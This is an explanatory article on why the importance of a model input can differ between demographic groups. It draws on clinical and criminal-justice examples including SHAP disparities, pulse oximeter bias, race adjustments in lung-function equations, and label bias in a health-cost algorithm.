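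Researchers comparing groups should record the difference between the groups each time they resample the patients and retrain the model. Resampling only the patients whose predictions are being explained, without retraining, leaves out the uncertainty in the model. Repeat visits by the same patient aren't independent, so the resampling should keep them together.

### Equally accurate models

Several models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, and *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes methods that measure importance across the set of near-optimal models instead of just one. Suppose heart rate and the triage score are almost interchangeable for predicting admission. One model might use the triage score for everyone, while another uses it for group A and heart rate for group B. Their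 predictions could be nearly the same, but only the second would show a large group difference in the triage score's importance.

An input's importance can vary considerably among accurate models for the same task. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares two collections of such models. In the first, made up only of decision trees, most models gave an input about prior offences an importance close to either zero or one on a common scale. In the second, which also included boosted trees and neural networks, the values clustered between 0.25 and 0.6. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites similar evidence from medicine, where changing the regularisation altered which genes a model selected without a matching change in accuracy.

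Bootstrapping may not reveal this, because an algorithm with the same settings can make the same arbitrary choice each time. Developers should also try other algorithms and settings, keep the models that predict about equally well, and report the range of group differences among them. If the difference changes direction between these models, the data can't be used to tell which group's predictions depend more on the input.

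### Searching for subgroups

So far the groups have been known in advance, but a disparity might affect only a combination, such as older women from one ethnic group. The number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all. Chang and colleagues developed a way to search for the subgroup in which an input's importance differs most from its importance overall. For SHAP, their main measure is

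disparity = | average SHAP value in the subgroup − average SHAP value in the whole dataset |

Their algorithm defines a subgroup by a weighted combination of sensitive characteristics, and people can belong to it partially. It takes one input at a time and works in three stages:

1. It calculates the importance of that input for every person.
2. It repeatedly proposes the subgroup with the most extreme total importance, while adjusting a penalty that keeps the subgroup within a chosen size range, such as 5% to 10% of the data.
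3. It stops when neither a different subgroup nor a different penalty would improve the result by more than a small tolerance.

The researchers searched for both unusually high and unusually low importance. They then measured the disparities on people whose data they hadn't used in the search, because a search over so many subgroups will always find some that look unusual by chance.

The reoffending model described earlier came from COMPAS, one of their four datasets, which contains records of US criminal defendants. In that model, prior offences were especially important for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, which was about 9% of the data. A separate model for this subgroup raised accuracy there by 7%, lowered the false alarm rate by 7.5%, and more than halved the disparity in SHAP values. Removing prior offences from the inputs reduced the fairness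 gaps moderately but made the predictions noticeably worse.

The improvement in accuracy suggests that the original model fitted this subgroup badly. The smaller SHAP disparity is weaker evidence, because a separate model may also use a new baseline. If the baseline is the subgroup itself, the signed SHAP values tend to average about zero whatever the weight is.

In another COMPAS result, the gap in predictions was much larger. Age had an average SHAP value of 0.41 in a subgroup defined mainly by being Asian American, compared with 0.012 overall. The model predicted reoffending 37 percentage points more often in that subgroup, and its false alarm rate there was 40 points higher.

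Because the measure uses signed averages, it depends on the mix of patients. In the triage example, the disparity would be 0.20 for each group, even though the weight is the same for both. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that part of a disparity could come from correlation between an input and the characteristics that define a subgroup. This is one reason they don't treat a large disparity as proof that the model is unfair. The subgroups the search finds still need the checks described above.

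### Explanations that fit some groups less well

An explanation can also be less accurate for one group than for another, particularly when the method approximates a complicated model with a simpler one. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the original model's predictions for cases similar to one person's. The explanation's fidelity is how closely the linear model reproduces those predictions.

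*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity in four datasets. The largest gap for LIME was in a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. LIME's explanations of that network were 21.4 percentage points less accurate for the worst-served racial group than on average.

The gaps were smaller in the study's medical dataset, which concerned deaths in intensive care. The accuracy of LIME's explanations differed between men and women by 1.4 points for a neural network and 1.1 points for logistic regression. But when the researchers used a small decision tree to imitate the logistic regression, the AUROC of the imitation differed by 8.1 points between the sexes. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the minority.

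SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used all the model's inputs, because its contributions add up to the prediction by design. The total is therefore right, but the share assigned to each input may not mean what a reader assumes. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer inputs, as developers often do to make it easier to read.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used simulated data to investigate the causes of these gaps, concentrating on LIME. The gaps grew when the training data covered only part of one group's range, when an important input was missing, and when the relationship between an input and the outcome differed by group. The last condition is a concern here because LIME may be least reliable when the weights ought to differ. Researchers can check for this by reporting fidelity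 separately for each group before comparing importance scores.

### Does similar importance mean a model is fair?

Comparing importance scores between groups doesn't prove whether a model treats them alike, even when the scores are similar. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, treated similar scores as a sign of fairness in a model they built with records from UCLA Health in Los Angeles. They compared the SHAP values of the 20 most important inputs in white patients with those in African American, Hispanic and East Asian patients.

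For most inputs, the average size of the SHAP values didn't differ significantly between groups. The exceptions were cancer screening, the length of the patient's record and a category of immunological findings. The researchers also calculated the correlation between each input's value and its SHAP value, and found no significant differences between groups. They interpreted these results as "reinforcing the fairness of our model's predictions".

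Neither comparison can support that conclusion. Suppose a non-urgent triage score has a weight of −2 in group A, where 40% of patients receive it, and −3 in group B, where 20% do. If each group serves as its own baseline, the importance is 0.96 in both. The weight is 50% larger in magnitude in group B, but the smaller share of patients who receive the score exactly offsets this.

The correlations are even less informative about the size of a weight. In a linear model, an input with a negative weight has a correlation of −1 with its SHAP values, whether the weight is −2 or −3. The correlations can show that an input moves predictions in the same direction in both groups, but not that its weight is the same size in both.

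Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of equality when a group is small. Each test set contained about 9,300 patients without a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis. If the set had the same mix as the full sample, about 570 of them would have been African American. Some of the diagnoses used as inputs are uncommon, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Even identical weights wouldn't settle the question, because the records may be unequal. Of African American patients, 5.8% had a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis, compared with an estimated true prevalence of 18.6%. For white patients the figures were 4.3% and 10%. Memory loss was the model's second most important input. If doctors also record memory loss less often for African American patients with the same symptoms, a model that gives recorded memory loss the same weight for everyone will miss more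 of them.

Tran and colleagues did run a more direct test. They changed the race or ethnicity in patients' records, left every other input alone and ran the model again. The share of Alzheimer's cases it detected changed by at most 3%. In a simpler comparison model, recoding African American patients as East Asian reduced the share detected by 10% on average. The small change in the main model is good evidence that recorded race had little direct effect on its predictions, although the test can't rule out an effect through proxy features.

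## When is a different weight for each group correct?

The correct weight for an input is the one that predicts patients' needs with the least error. It can differ between groups because of the recording and intrinsic differences described earlier, even if nobody has treated either group unfairly. Forcing the weights to be equal in such cases makes the predictions worse.

### How much weight a noisy signal deserves

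Economists worked out the basic theory while studying hiring. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered employers who know an applicant's test score and race but not the applicant's true skill. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated his model and criticized it. The same mathematics applies to a clinical reading that measures a patient's need imperfectly:

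signal = need + noise

Noise here means random error that averages zero and has no connection with need. The best prediction is a compromise between the signal and the average need in the patient's group:

predicted need = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average

*w* = var(need) / (var(need) + var(noise))

The variance, written var, measures how much a quantity varies between patients. The weight *w* is the signal's reliability, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences in need.

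Suppose need has a variance of 1 in both groups, while the noise has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. The correct weights are then 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. If average need is the same in both groups, a signal 2 units above average leads to a prediction 1.6 units above average in group A, but only 1.0 in group B. A signal 2 units below average leads to predictions 1.6 and 1.0 units below average. A patient from group B therefore gets a lower prediction than a patient from group A with the same signal when that signal is above average, and a higher one when it is below.

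If the two groups are the same size, the best single weight is about 0.62, which is too small for group A and too large for group B. Using it raises the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.24 in group A and from 0.50 to 0.53 in group B.

A constant error does not change the signal's reliability, as Aigner and Cain point out. If the signal reads one unit too high for everyone in group B, the model only has to lower its predictions for that group by a fixed amount. In the regression formula from the first section, this changes *b*₂ but not *b*₃.

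The weights can also differ when the noise is equal, if need varies more in one group than in the other. With a noise variance of 0.25, a group whose need has a variance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.8. Phelps assumed that skill varied more among Black workers, which would make the test more informative about them. Aigner and Cain found this result unappealing and cited evidence that a US college admissions test predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. The formula can't settle this dispute because it gives a weight for any variances.

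The correct weight does not make the predictions equally useful to both groups. Suppose need and noise follow normal distributions, and a hospital reserves beds for patients whose predicted need is more than one unit above average. About 16% of each group truly have that much need. With the correct weights, the hospital selects 13% of group A and 8% of group B, because the noisier signal keeps more of group B's predictions near the average. Aigner and Cain describe the same effect among employers who hire only from the top of the test scores. A larger weight would select more patients from group B, but more of those selected would have less need than the threshold. Only a better signal would select more patients from group B without making the selection less accurate.

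### Family history and colorectal cancer

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found a large difference in weight using an outcome label. They studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from 12 southeastern US states, 69% of them Black and the rest white. None had a history of colorectal cancer when they joined. The label was whether they developed it within ten years, based on follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records.

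A family history of colorectal cancer normally indicates a higher risk. In regressions that also included age, white participants who reported one had 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease (95% interval 1.25–2.38). For Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72–1.29), so a reported family history was almost useless for predicting their risk.

The researchers then compared two models that both included standard risk factors such as smoking, body weight and past screening. One left out race, while the other included race and an interaction between race and family history.

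| Odds ratio for colorectal cancer | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| Reported family history, white participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Reported family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Black vs white, no reported family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black vs white, reported family history | 1 | 0.78 |

The interaction term was 0.56 (0.37–0.87), which is the ratio between the two family history weights in the last column. The model without race used one compromise weight for both groups, much like the 0.62 in the invented example. It predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for white participants, and the second model reduced both errors. However, the second model ranked patients only slightly better, with the AUROC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

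The change had a larger effect on who would count as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predictions under the first model and 74.4% under the second. Most of this increase must come from the higher baseline risk in the third row of the table, because only 6.7% of participants reported a family history and the new weight makes a family history count for less among Black participants.

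Zink and colleagues attribute the difference in weight to poorer information about Black participants' family history. Black participants had 1.69 times the odds of saying they didn't know their family history, and 0.68 times the odds of reporting a known one, even though they developed the cancer more often. A relative's cancer indicates risk whether or not the participant knows about it, so people with an unknown family history raise the average risk of the group recorded as having none. This narrows the difference in risk between that group and people with a recorded family history. This would be a recording difference, since the two weights should move closer together if everyone's family history were accurate.

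Unreported family histories can't easily explain the whole difference, though. Suppose a family history multiplies risk by 1.8, and 15% of Black participants have one but only 6% report it. Those who report it would still have about 1.7 times the risk of those who don't, because people with an unreported history are a small part of the second group. False reports would lower the ratio more. If half of the reported histories were also wrong, perhaps because a relative had a different cancer, the ratio would fall to about 1.3, which is within the study's margin of error for Black participants.

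The pattern persisted when the researchers treated "don't know" as a separate answer, when they accounted for income, education and insurance, and when they changed the definition of the cancer outcome. None of these checks can detect participants who gave a definite but mistaken answer. There is good evidence that recording errors explain part of the difference, but the study doesn't establish how much.

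### Pulse oximeters

Researchers can measure a pulse oximeter's recording error directly by comparing each reading with a blood sample. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) explains how skin pigment could produce both a constant error and noise. The device shines red and infrared light through the skin, usually from light-emitting diodes that each produce a range of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, which changes the mix of wavelengths that gets through and makes the device read too high. Melanin is also unevenly distributed, so a small movement of the sensor can change the reading.

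Benner and colleagues used pooled results from earlier studies, in which readings exceeded true oxygen saturation by an average of 1.16 percentage points in Black patients and 0.44 in white patients. The standard deviation of the error was 4.48 points in Black patients and 3.80 in white patients. If true saturation has a standard deviation of 4 points in both groups, the reliability formula gives the reading a weight of 0.44 for Black patients and 0.53 for white patients. A model estimating true saturation should therefore give the reading about 16% less weight for Black patients and also correct for their larger average error.

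*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 intensive care patients in England, and measured skin colour with an instrument instead of relying on race. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

That small error had a large effect near a decision threshold. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin. A constant error would produce both results without changing how well the reading separates patients with low oxygen from the rest. But the AUROC also tended to be lower on darker skin, which suggests that the readings were less informative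 too.

The reliability formula assumes that a reading moves one point for every point of true saturation. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* challenges that assumption with experiments on live pigs, in which pigmented skin dampened the device's response to changes in oxygen. Suppose the reading moves only 0.8 points for each true point, and true saturation again has a standard deviation of 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the correct weight rises from 0.80 to 0.90, because each point of the reading now represents a larger change in true saturation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4.48, the weight falls slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42. Developers therefore need paired readings and blood samples from both groups to find the correct weight.

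In the Boston model, oxygen saturation was more important for Black children than for white children. Extra noise would usually lower the weight, so it is not an obvious explanation. The difference could instead come from the mix of oxygen levels in each group or from the doctors' decisions.

Oximeter errors can also affect other clinical scores. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Clinicians often count a breathing disturbance only if blood oxygen drops by a set amount. The share of disturbances that met a 4% threshold was 21% lower in Black participants in one group of volunteers and 20% lower in another. A severity score based on heart rate showed no comparable gap. Among Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with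 later cardiovascular disease or death, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association.

The sleep researchers want measurements that work for everyone, and don't recommend different thresholds by race. Such measurements would remove the reason for a different weight. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, offers early evidence that this is possible. A prototype using lasers gave almost the same readings for people with dark and light skin, while the two groups' readings on ordinary oximeters diverged as oxygen fell.

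For now, developers have to work with data from existing devices. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance from the FDA, the US device regulator, recommends new accuracy tests, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. Martin and colleagues note that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones, which is as large as the largest difference they observed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalizing the guidance was a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year.

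### Differences that better instruments wouldn't remove

Lung volume is a clear physiological case for different weights. Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, and the result depends on body size as well as health, so clinicians compare it with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026, *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*). A one-litre loss is a third of the volume for someone whose healthy lungs would hold three litres, but only a fifth for someone whose lungs would hold five. A model that receives volumes in litres should therefore give each lost litre more weight in a group with smaller lungs, and this difference in weights is intrinsic.

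Spirometry equations have also adjusted for race, which is much harder to justify. In 1974, researchers studying asbestos workers proposed separate standards for Black and white men, and attributed the gap in lung volume to body shape. Equations published in 2012 gave different expected values for white patients, Black patients and two groups of Asian patients. The main objection is that race may stand in for unmeasured causes, such as polluted air, dangerous work or poverty. If these have damaged a patient's lungs, a lower expected value makes the damage look normal, and the doctor may miss a disease.

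Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, developed a method called ARC to look for the factors that race stands in for in clinical equations. They used data from 159,893 adults with no history of smoking or lung disease, drawn from UK Biobank, a British research database, and NHANES, a US health survey. After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants could blow out less air than white participants, by 871 ml in the British data and 687 ml in the American.

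Standing height explained 17% of this gap in Britain and 5% in the United States. Sitting height, which depends mainly on the length of the trunk, explained a further 8% in Britain and 26% in the United States. If two people are the same height, the one with longer legs has a shorter trunk and less room for the lungs. Part of the racial adjustment had therefore been substituting for sitting height, which clinics could measure with a chair and a ruler.

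The researchers then tested how much race still improved the predictions for Black participants as they added more body measurements. They fitted the equations to British data and tested them on both populations.

| Measurements in the equation, besides age and sex | Reduction in error from adding race, UK | Reduction in error from adding race, US |
|---|---|---|
| Standing height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
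| Standing and sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| Standing height, sitting height and waist | 40.3% | 0.9% |

Race became almost redundant in the US data but remained very useful in the British data, possibly because the racial difference learned in Britain didn't match the one in the United States. For Hispanic participants in the US survey, whom the British equations had to classify as "other", adding race to the same three equations increased the error by 22% to 36%. A stable biological difference between races should transfer better between countries.

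Measures of smoke, dust and air pollution explained almost none of the racial gap. But Shah and colleagues had data mostly on current exposures, and lungs develop through childhood and adolescence. They also note that body measurements may reflect the conditions in which someone grew up. A difference explained by sitting height could therefore have a partly social cause.

Removing race doesn't avoid assumptions about these causes. The American and European lung societies now recommend an equation that gives everyone of the same age, sex and height the same expected volume, averaged across racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated how far this moves a Black patient's expected value towards that of a white patient:

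share of gap removed = (averaged value − value for Black patients) / (value for white patients − value for Black patients)

The result was 62%. If the old equations expected 3.0 litres from a Black patient and 3.5 from a similar white patient, the new one would expect about 3.31 from both. This adjustment is right if harmful conditions cause 62% of the gap. An earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others attributed only 26.3% of the gap to social conditions. That figure may be too low, since such a study can count only the conditions recorded in its data.

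Whether a model should treat the groups differently also depends on what it predicts. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a 2012 study in which a given lung volume was associated with the same risk of death in Black and white people. That result is a reason for a model that predicts death to treat the same volume alike in both groups, whatever caused the difference in their average volumes.

They also warn against choosing an equation by how well it predicts outcomes. A weight can improve a prediction without describing the patient's lungs correctly. When they used a deliberately crude equation that set the same expected volume for every adult, its scores predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for the race-averaged equation and 0.604 for the race-specific one. The crude scores probably did well because low volume is also a sign of older age.

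### When the input is itself a judgement

A triage score can be unreliable because the nurse misses sick patients or because the nurse gives urgent scores to patients who aren't very sick. These errors affect the correct weight differently. Suppose there are 200 Black patients and 200 white patients, and each group has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. Half of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients truly need admission.

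In the reference case, nurses give an urgent score to 90 high-risk and 20 low-risk patients. Of these 110 patients, 47 (42.7%) need admission, compared with 13 of the 90 non-urgent patients (14.4%). The difference of 28.3 percentage points is the score's correct weight if the model has no other information.

| How nurses assign scores | Scored urgent | Need if urgent | Need if non-urgent | Contrast |
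|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 90 high-risk and 20 low-risk urgent | 55% | 42.7% | 14.4% | 28.3 points |
| Over-triage: 90 high-risk and 30 low-risk urgent | 60% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 25.0 points |
| Under-triage: 70 high-risk and 20 low-risk urgent | 45% | 41.1% | 20.9% | 20.2 points |
| Stricter standard: 80 high-risk and 10 low-risk urgent | 45% | 45.6% | 17.3% | 28.3 points |

The score deserves more weight for Black patients if nurses over-triage white patients, and less if they under-triage Black patients, provided they score the other group as in the reference case. An audit that counted only urgent scores could not distinguish these errors, because Black patients receive fewer urgent scores in both cases and the gap can be the same size. For example, if nurses gave urgent scores to 40 low-risk white patients instead of 30, the gap would be 10 percentage points, the same as under-triage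 produces, but the score would still deserve more weight for Black patients.

The last row describes nurses who require stronger signs of illness before giving a Black patient an urgent score. They miss more high-risk Black patients but also give fewer urgent scores to low-risk ones. In this example the two changes cancel out, so the contrast is the same as in the reference case. At either score, the rate of need is about 3 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The model should therefore raise its predictions for Black patients by that amount and use the same weight, in percentage points, for both groups. An oximeter that reads too high by a constant amount calls for the same kind of correction.

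A real model also receives vital signs, diagnoses and other information, so the correct weight for the triage score depends on what the nurse's judgement adds to them. If a nurse misses a high-risk child whose heart rate is clearly abnormal, a model trained on accurate outcomes can rely more on heart rate and less on the score. But if the signs of illness were visible only to the nurse, the model can't recover the information missing from the score.

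The Boston model lowered its predictions more for Black children than for white children when the triage score was non-urgent. If white children were over-triaged, that could justify some extra weight on the score for Black children. But in the example, doctors who admitted strictly by need would then admit a larger share of Black than white patients with urgent scores (42.7% against 40.0%), and nearly equal shares of those with non-urgent scores. The Boston doctors instead admitted Black children less often than matched white children with the same score.

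If nurses were instead under-triaging Black children, the model should lower its predictions for non-urgent scores by less for Black children than for white children. Only evidence about the children's actual need could show that nurses were under-triaging them.

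## How do disparities in human decisions enter the weights?

The correct weights in the previous section came from knowing each patient's need, but a model of admissions learns from doctors' decisions. A disparity in those decisions can change the weight of an input, shift every prediction for one group by the same amount, or even push the predictions in the opposite direction. The result depends on what doctors do differently for each group, and on which label and patients the developers use.

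### Admission as a threshold rule

Suppose a doctor forms an impression of how much a child needs a bed. Part of the impression comes from the triage score, and part from things nobody records, such as how the child looks. The doctor admits the child if the total passes a threshold:

admit if *w* × *U* + unrecorded impression > *c*

*U* is the urgency of the score, counted upwards as before. The doctor's weight *w* and threshold *c* may both differ by group. If the unrecorded impressions follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, then in suitable units the admissions follow the regression formula from the first section:

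log-odds of admission = *wU* − *c*

A stricter threshold for group B makes *b*₂ negative and leaves *b*₃ at zero. If doctors rely on the score more heavily for group B, *b*₃ is positive.

Neither formula contains the child's actual need. Suppose one step of urgency should add 1 to the log-odds of admission in both groups, but doctors act as if it should add 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. With more records, the model's weight for group B approaches 1.5, not 1. Testing the model on later admissions by the same doctors would make the mistaken weight look accurate.

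The model's weights can also differ between groups when doctors use the same *w* and *c* for everyone. If *s* is the spread of the doctors' unrecorded impressions, the log-odds of admission are (*wU* − *c*) / *s*. If doctors learn more from talking to white families than to Black families, *s* would be larger for white children, and the recorded score would predict white children's admission less strongly.

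This could explain much of the Boston pattern. If the department's overall admission rates stand in for the white rates, and the spread is 13% smaller for Black children, the gaps in log-odds at ESI 2, 3 and 4 would be −0.05, −0.26 and −0.70. The matched comparisons gave −0.15, −0.40 and −0.69. The doctors may therefore have given the score no extra weight for Black children, but relied less on everything else. That would still be a disparity in care, but training doctors to interpret triage scores differently wouldn't fix it.

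### When a stricter threshold looks like a different weight

A difference in threshold alone can look like a difference in weight if researchers measure the weight in percentage points. For example, an urgent score might add 2 to the log-odds in both groups, while non-urgent patients start at −2 in group A and −3 in group B because doctors apply a stricter threshold to group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
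|---|---|---|
| Admission rate, non-urgent | 12% | 5% |
| Admission rate, urgent | 50% | 27% |
| Increase in percentage points | 38 | 22 |
| Urgent rate divided by non-urgent rate | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Increase in log-odds | 2 | 2 |

The score seems to matter less for group B than for group A when its effect is measured in percentage points, more when measured as a ratio of rates, and equally when measured in log-odds. The comparison in percentage points also depends on how common admission is. If non-urgent patients started at log-odds of 0 in group A and −1 in group B instead, the increases would be 38 points in group A and 46 in group B.

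Log-odds separate the threshold from the weight in this example only because the impressions in it follow a logistic distribution with the same spread in both groups. Admissions data can't confirm that real impressions do, since nobody recorded them. Researchers who find a group difference in weight should therefore report it on more than one scale, and be cautious if it appears on only one.

### Health care costs as a label for need

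In the best-known case of label bias, many people's decisions together produce the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme is meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm's label was a patient's total medical costs over a year. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and didn't include race.

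The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, which automatically selected people above the 97th percentile of the score. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

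The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

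They then trained three new models the same way, again without race, but with different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
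| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. Even that may be too low, because a condition counts only if a clinician has recorded it, and people who get less care have fewer chances of a diagnosis. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, which measures the size of the original gap, not the effect of a new label.

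The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and costs, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. The hospital asked them to consider patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

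*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) also found that the label mattered. It compares groups by how readily an algorithm can learn from their data. Among patients at high predicted risk, Black and white patients differed clearly on this measure when the label was total costs, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained even with the chronic-conditions label.

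### From a biased label to a biased weight

Obermeyer and colleagues compared predictions rather than weights. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue more generally that predicting a mismeasured substitute for the intended outcome can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely. They also consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. For example, checking the cost algorithm against recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

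Whether the bias reaches a particular weight depends on how the error in the label varies with the input. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) explains that if a label's error is correlated with an input, the prediction errors can be too. For a linear regression with one input, the relationship is simple:

learned weight = correct weight + change in the label's error per unit of the input

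Suppose each chronic condition requires $3,000 of care a year, and white patients receive all of it. If Black patients receive $1,800 less regardless of how many conditions they have, the learned weight is $3,000 per condition in both groups, and only the starting level is lower for Black patients. But if Black patients receive 80% of the care each condition requires, the learned weight for them falls to $2,400 per condition. Among patients with three conditions, both patterns produce the same $1,800 gap, so we can't tell from an average gap whether the weights differ.

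Labels can go wrong in several ways. Li and colleagues distinguish labels that measure the wrong thing, such as cost instead of health, from labels that measure the right thing less accurately for some groups, such as pulse oximeter readings when a model has to predict blood oxygen. Labels can also reflect human judgement that systematically disfavours a group, which is the concern with admissions.

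Li and colleagues' formal definition of label bias compares only how often the labels are correct in each group, so it can miss errors that go in opposite directions. If doctors wrongly admit 10% of group A and wrongly send home 10% of group B, the labels are correct equally often in both groups, but the errors favour group A.

Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, propose testing for label bias by checking whether a label that follows from need, such as costs or admissions, still depends on group among people with the same need. They also warn that improving a model's fit to a biased label can make it less fair. A developer might add race as an input, or fit separate models for each group, to predict admissions more accurately. If the admissions are biased, the extra accuracy comes from copying the bias more closely.

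*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the cost algorithm to examine a different remedy, which is to leave out some inputs.

### Outcomes that doctors choose to reveal

Outcome labels can avoid this problem unless they are the selective labels described in the first section. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) point out in *Who is Tested for Heart Attack and Who Should Be* that doctors implicitly judge risk when they choose whom to test for a heart attack. Untested patients have no result to use as a label. Medical statisticians have studied this as verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*.

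Rambachan and Roth developed their model for police searches, in which officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them. The same steps apply to medical tests:

1. Each patient has a recorded history *X*, a group *R* (0 for group A and 1 for group B), and signs *U* that the doctor notices but doesn't record. *Y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise.
2. The doctor uses all of this information to estimate the patient's risk correctly.
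3. The doctor tests patients in group A if their risk is at least *c*, and patients in group B if it is at least *c* + *τ*. The size of *τ* measures the bias.
4. Developers know *X*, *R* and which patients had a test, but they know *Y* only for tested patients and never know *U*.

The testing rule is therefore

test if E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* + *τR*

where E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] is the estimated risk. In the police version, bias lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians and produces more searches. Rambachan and Roth show that the same reasoning holds when bias raises the threshold and produces fewer labels.

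Their theorems describe how predictions for group B change as *τ* grows, among patients with the same record. If the label is the decision to test, the predictions fall or stay the same, because doctors test fewer of these patients (Theorem 2). If the label is the test result and developers use only tested patients, the predictions rise or stay the same (Theorem 1). The proof splits the prediction into two parts:

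prediction = average risk for this record + average extra risk that doctors noticed in the patients they tested

Raising the threshold leaves only patients who looked sicker to the doctor, so the second part grows. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The model does inherit the bias if developers keep everyone in the data and count untested patients as healthy, because each sick patient the doctor fails to test becomes a false negative (Theorem 3).

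These theorems concern predictions, but a small example shows that the weights can change as well. Each group has 300 non-urgent patients, 100 each at risks of 2%, 10% and 30%. It also has 300 urgent patients, 100 each at risks of 30%, 50% and 70%. Risk varies within each triage level because of signs that only the doctor sees. Doctors test patients in group A if their risk is at least 5%, but patients in group B only if their risk is at least 20%.

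| Label | Non-urgent, group A | Non-urgent, group B | Urgent, both groups | Weight of urgency in A | Weight of urgency in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True disease | 14% | 14% | 50% | 36 points | 36 points |
| Whether the doctor tested | 67% | 33% | 100% | 33 points | 67 points |
| Result, tested patients only | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Result, untested counted as healthy | 13% | 10% | 50% | 37 points | 40 points |

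A model of the doctors' decisions gives urgency twice as much weight in group B as in group A. Training on tested patients alone makes the weight smaller in group B, and counting untested patients as healthy makes it slightly larger. The rows for test results have the same pattern in log-odds. The patients and their true risks are identical in both groups, so every difference comes from the doctors' threshold and the developers' choice of data.

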